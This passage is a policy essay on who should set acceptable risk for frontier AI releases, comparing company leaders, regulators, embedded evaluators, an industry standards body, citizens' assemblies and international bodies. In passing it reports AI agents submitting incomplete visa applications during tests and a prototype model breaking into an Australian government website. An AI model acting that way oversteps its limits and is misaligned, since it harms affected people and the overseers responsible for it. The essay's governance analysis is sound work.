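The Trump administration has mostly left all three questions to the developers. The White House Accord is voluntary and provides for no government-appointed auditor, and Trump has said he sees substantial self-regulation in the industry, according to Business Standard. Mark Zuckerberg wants even less coordination. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta believes each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products and that no outside body, private or public, should govern AI.

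The best argument for letting executives decide is that they see the test results first and can hold a model back the same day. They sometimes hold back without being legally required to. Anthropic, for example, delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for capabilities research on the next one, and has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

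Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman in 2023, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had joined the board with some hope that OpenAI's nonprofit control could be a model for others. When they used that control to dismiss Altman, he was back within days. A better-prepared board might have prevailed, but a structure that depends on part-time directors making no mistakes is not very strong.

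In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. He believes Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its November listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. It released two new frontier models the same month. Amodei accepts part of the objection, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

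### Elected governments

A government can set rules that bind both a careful developer and its rival, and voters can remove the people who chose those rules. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", MeriTalk reported. He said that developers are responsible for what their products do and that the Force was considering compulsory incident reports. One of his examples was Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August.

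But police officers enforce rules that others write, and Congress has not decided how much risk a developer may take. Clayton also said he did not want to hold developers back. His metaphor fits punishing a break-in better than deciding whether to release a model that might cause one.

Amodei would give the government more power than Clayton has proposed. In June he called for binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and said the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let its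 outside evaluator block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this difference sharp.

Amodei's November outline also includes a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough. They have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

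On 10 November, Australia's government promised binding rules that would require frontier developers operating in the country to secure their models, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly to the government. A new regulator would enforce these duties. The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition precise enough to show which models the rules would cover (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). A government review published the same day recommended considering fixed deadlines for reporting misbehaving models and exploring legal protection for companies that report near misses.

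Lawmaking is slow, and this is the usual objection. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in The Lord of the Rings. The comparison fits legislatures, but an agency that already has the power to act can be quick. The American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash in 2019, though it was one of the last major regulators to do so and had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work.

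Companies can also influence the rules. According to 李's summary of reporting based on unnamed sources, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator for AI and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Companies that ask for regulation can benefit from it too. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, because the government would make rivals adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. Toner and McCauley also favoured regulation but warned against rules that protect the first companies in the market.

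An elected government may also choose more risk than the developers would. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins," and has rejected calls for a slowdown. People who want more caution may dislike that choice, but their dislike doesn't show that he lacked the right to make it. Voters can change their minds, and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

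Outside evaluators are well placed to estimate the size of the risk because they can have both technical skill and some distance from the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that each frontier developer give a team of them permanent access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents and help to assess how models behave during and after training.

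Anthropic began with the nonprofit METR. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

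These terms are better than the ones developers first wanted. CNA also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Mowshowitz welcomes the access but thinks the companies have only partly kept the promise of employee-like access.

Christiano thinks the world should judge developers by behaviour and results it can verify, which depends on arrangements like these. The public can't check a developer's training records on its own, and for the worst risks it can't wait for results, because a catastrophe would come too late to be useful evidence. Outsiders would have to judge earlier behaviour, such as whether a company delays a model after a bad test and how soon it reports an escape.

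### Who pays and accredits the evaluators

Karpf asks who would pay evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff. If the company pays them well, they depend on it. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there. METR partly avoids financial dependence on developers because it is funded mainly by donations and has said that it does not take payment from them for its evaluations. That funding does not stop its evaluators from seeking better-paid jobs at the companies they evaluate.

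Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. This rule addresses financial ties better than social ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises the disclosure but thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

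A law could at least make the audits compulsory. California dropped that requirement from its 2025 AI law, and Illinois' SB 315, which Anthropic supported, is meant to impose it. Such a law does not by itself make auditors independent, because a developer that dislikes one auditor may be able to hire another. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has the same weakness. It would require each frontier developer to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, so the developer would still choose its own evaluator.

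California legislators have also considered a public register of AI auditors. Under AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to it. A register would help expose dishonest auditors, but enrolment would not prove that an auditor could recognise a dangerous model.

### The standards body that three developers want

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to accredit auditors through their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

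Besides accrediting auditors, the body would set standards for reporting accidents, work out what the companies' voluntary promises require in practice and determine which models need an evaluation. Its founders have not decided whether it would test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough money and expertise.

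Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned AI standards body on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI body would start without compulsory membership or federal oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a body with government backing, which would have been closer to FINRA.

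Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face the first evaluations, although their models could qualify later. Some people in the industry fear that the founders would write standards that keep competitors out.

The reported candidates for its leadership also show how few people there are to choose from. They include Arati Prabhakar, who served on the Homeland Security board; Condoleezza Rice, whom the Super Intelligence Force's charter reportedly names as a participant; and David Friedberg, a PCAST member. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, are possible scientific advisers, though the companies had not approached everyone on the list. If Christiano and Barnes both accepted, a member of OpenAI's safety committee and the head of Anthropic's main evaluator would be advising on the standards for their own work.

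The founders could deal with much of the concern about auditors by paying them from a common fund and assigning them at random, as in the Indian experiment on pollution audits.

### The affected public

People who would suffer from an AI disaster have an obvious claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who founded the Collective Intelligence Project, have argued for "alignment assemblies" that bring ordinary people into decisions about AI. Amodei also writes that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology and that a slower pace would allow time for public deliberation.

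In opinion surveys, large majorities favour caution:

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 American adults | 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI; 21% worried that it would go too far |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, late 2024 | 3,513 British residents | 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product |
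| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | 80% preferred to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever |

The last of these comes from a group that campaigns against the rapid development of such systems, so its wording deserves more scrutiny than Pew's. All four surveys predate the break-ins of 2026. The British result is the most relevant to who may order a stop. But people may support regulation without trusting regulators. In the Pew survey, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively.

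A developer could not use any of these answers to judge whether 18% is low enough. In a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot can study such a question for days, hear from experts and change their minds. Belgium convened 60 citizens in 2024 to discuss AI policy for the European Union. In Britain, a panel of 11 people followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and recommended a global governing body that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments. But 11 people are too few to represent a country, and neither group had to set a limit on risk.

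A citizens' assembly could decide how much AI risk to accept if a legislature asked it to. For example, it might decide how sure a developer must be that a model is below a danger threshold before releasing it. The organisers would greatly influence the answer because they would choose the experts, and many experts in this field have worked for the developers. Members of an assembly also don't face the voters afterwards, so their recommendations would still need approval from an elected body.

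### International bodies

The people at risk often live outside the developer's country. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website that held health statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Australians had no vote on the American rules that applied to OpenAI's tests. Australia can now set conditions for companies that operate there, but its new regulator will have little control over a test in California.

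The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that leading scientists called in the summer of 2026 for a new international body to coordinate efforts to contain AI risks. Christiano thinks that getting the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level would take both domestic and international coordination. Amodei makes coordination with China one of his three steps, but warns that it would be hard to check whether each side was keeping its word.

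No existing international body can order an AI developer to stop. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI assesses evidence and doesn't recommend policies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates of such a body often cite as a model, can inspect nuclear sites and report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it can't shut down a reactor. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, can each veto the Council's decisions. An international body would probably work best at first as a place to agree on common tests and report accidents, with national governments keeping the power to stop a release.

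### What would happen to the invented model

The developer in the invented case has two weeks before its rival's release. The table assumes that each kind of decision-maker is competent and has only the powers its supporters propose.

| Who decides | Likely result | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | The developer releases the model, perhaps with more monitoring | Outsiders bear most of the damage |
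| A government agency with power to block | Both models wait for more tests | The agency lacks skilled testers, or its political masters want to stay ahead of China |
| Evaluators without power to block | They warn that 50 attempts are too few | Both companies release anyway |
| An industry standards body | Both models wait, if its standards require more attempts | The rival is not a member |
| The public, through a rule set in advance | It depends on the rule | No assembly could meet and study the case in two weeks |
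| An international body | Both models wait, even if the rival is abroad | A powerful government refuses to cooperate |

These bodies can share the work. Evaluators could report the plausible range of 10% to 31%, a legislature could set the rule after hearing from a citizens' assembly, and an agency could apply it to both companies. The outcome would depend largely on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model's rate is below 20%, it has to wait, because the rate could be as high as 31%. If the agency must show that the rate is at or above 20%, the developer may release the model, because the rate could be as low as 10%. The evaluators can't choose between these rules, because their evidence is the same under both.
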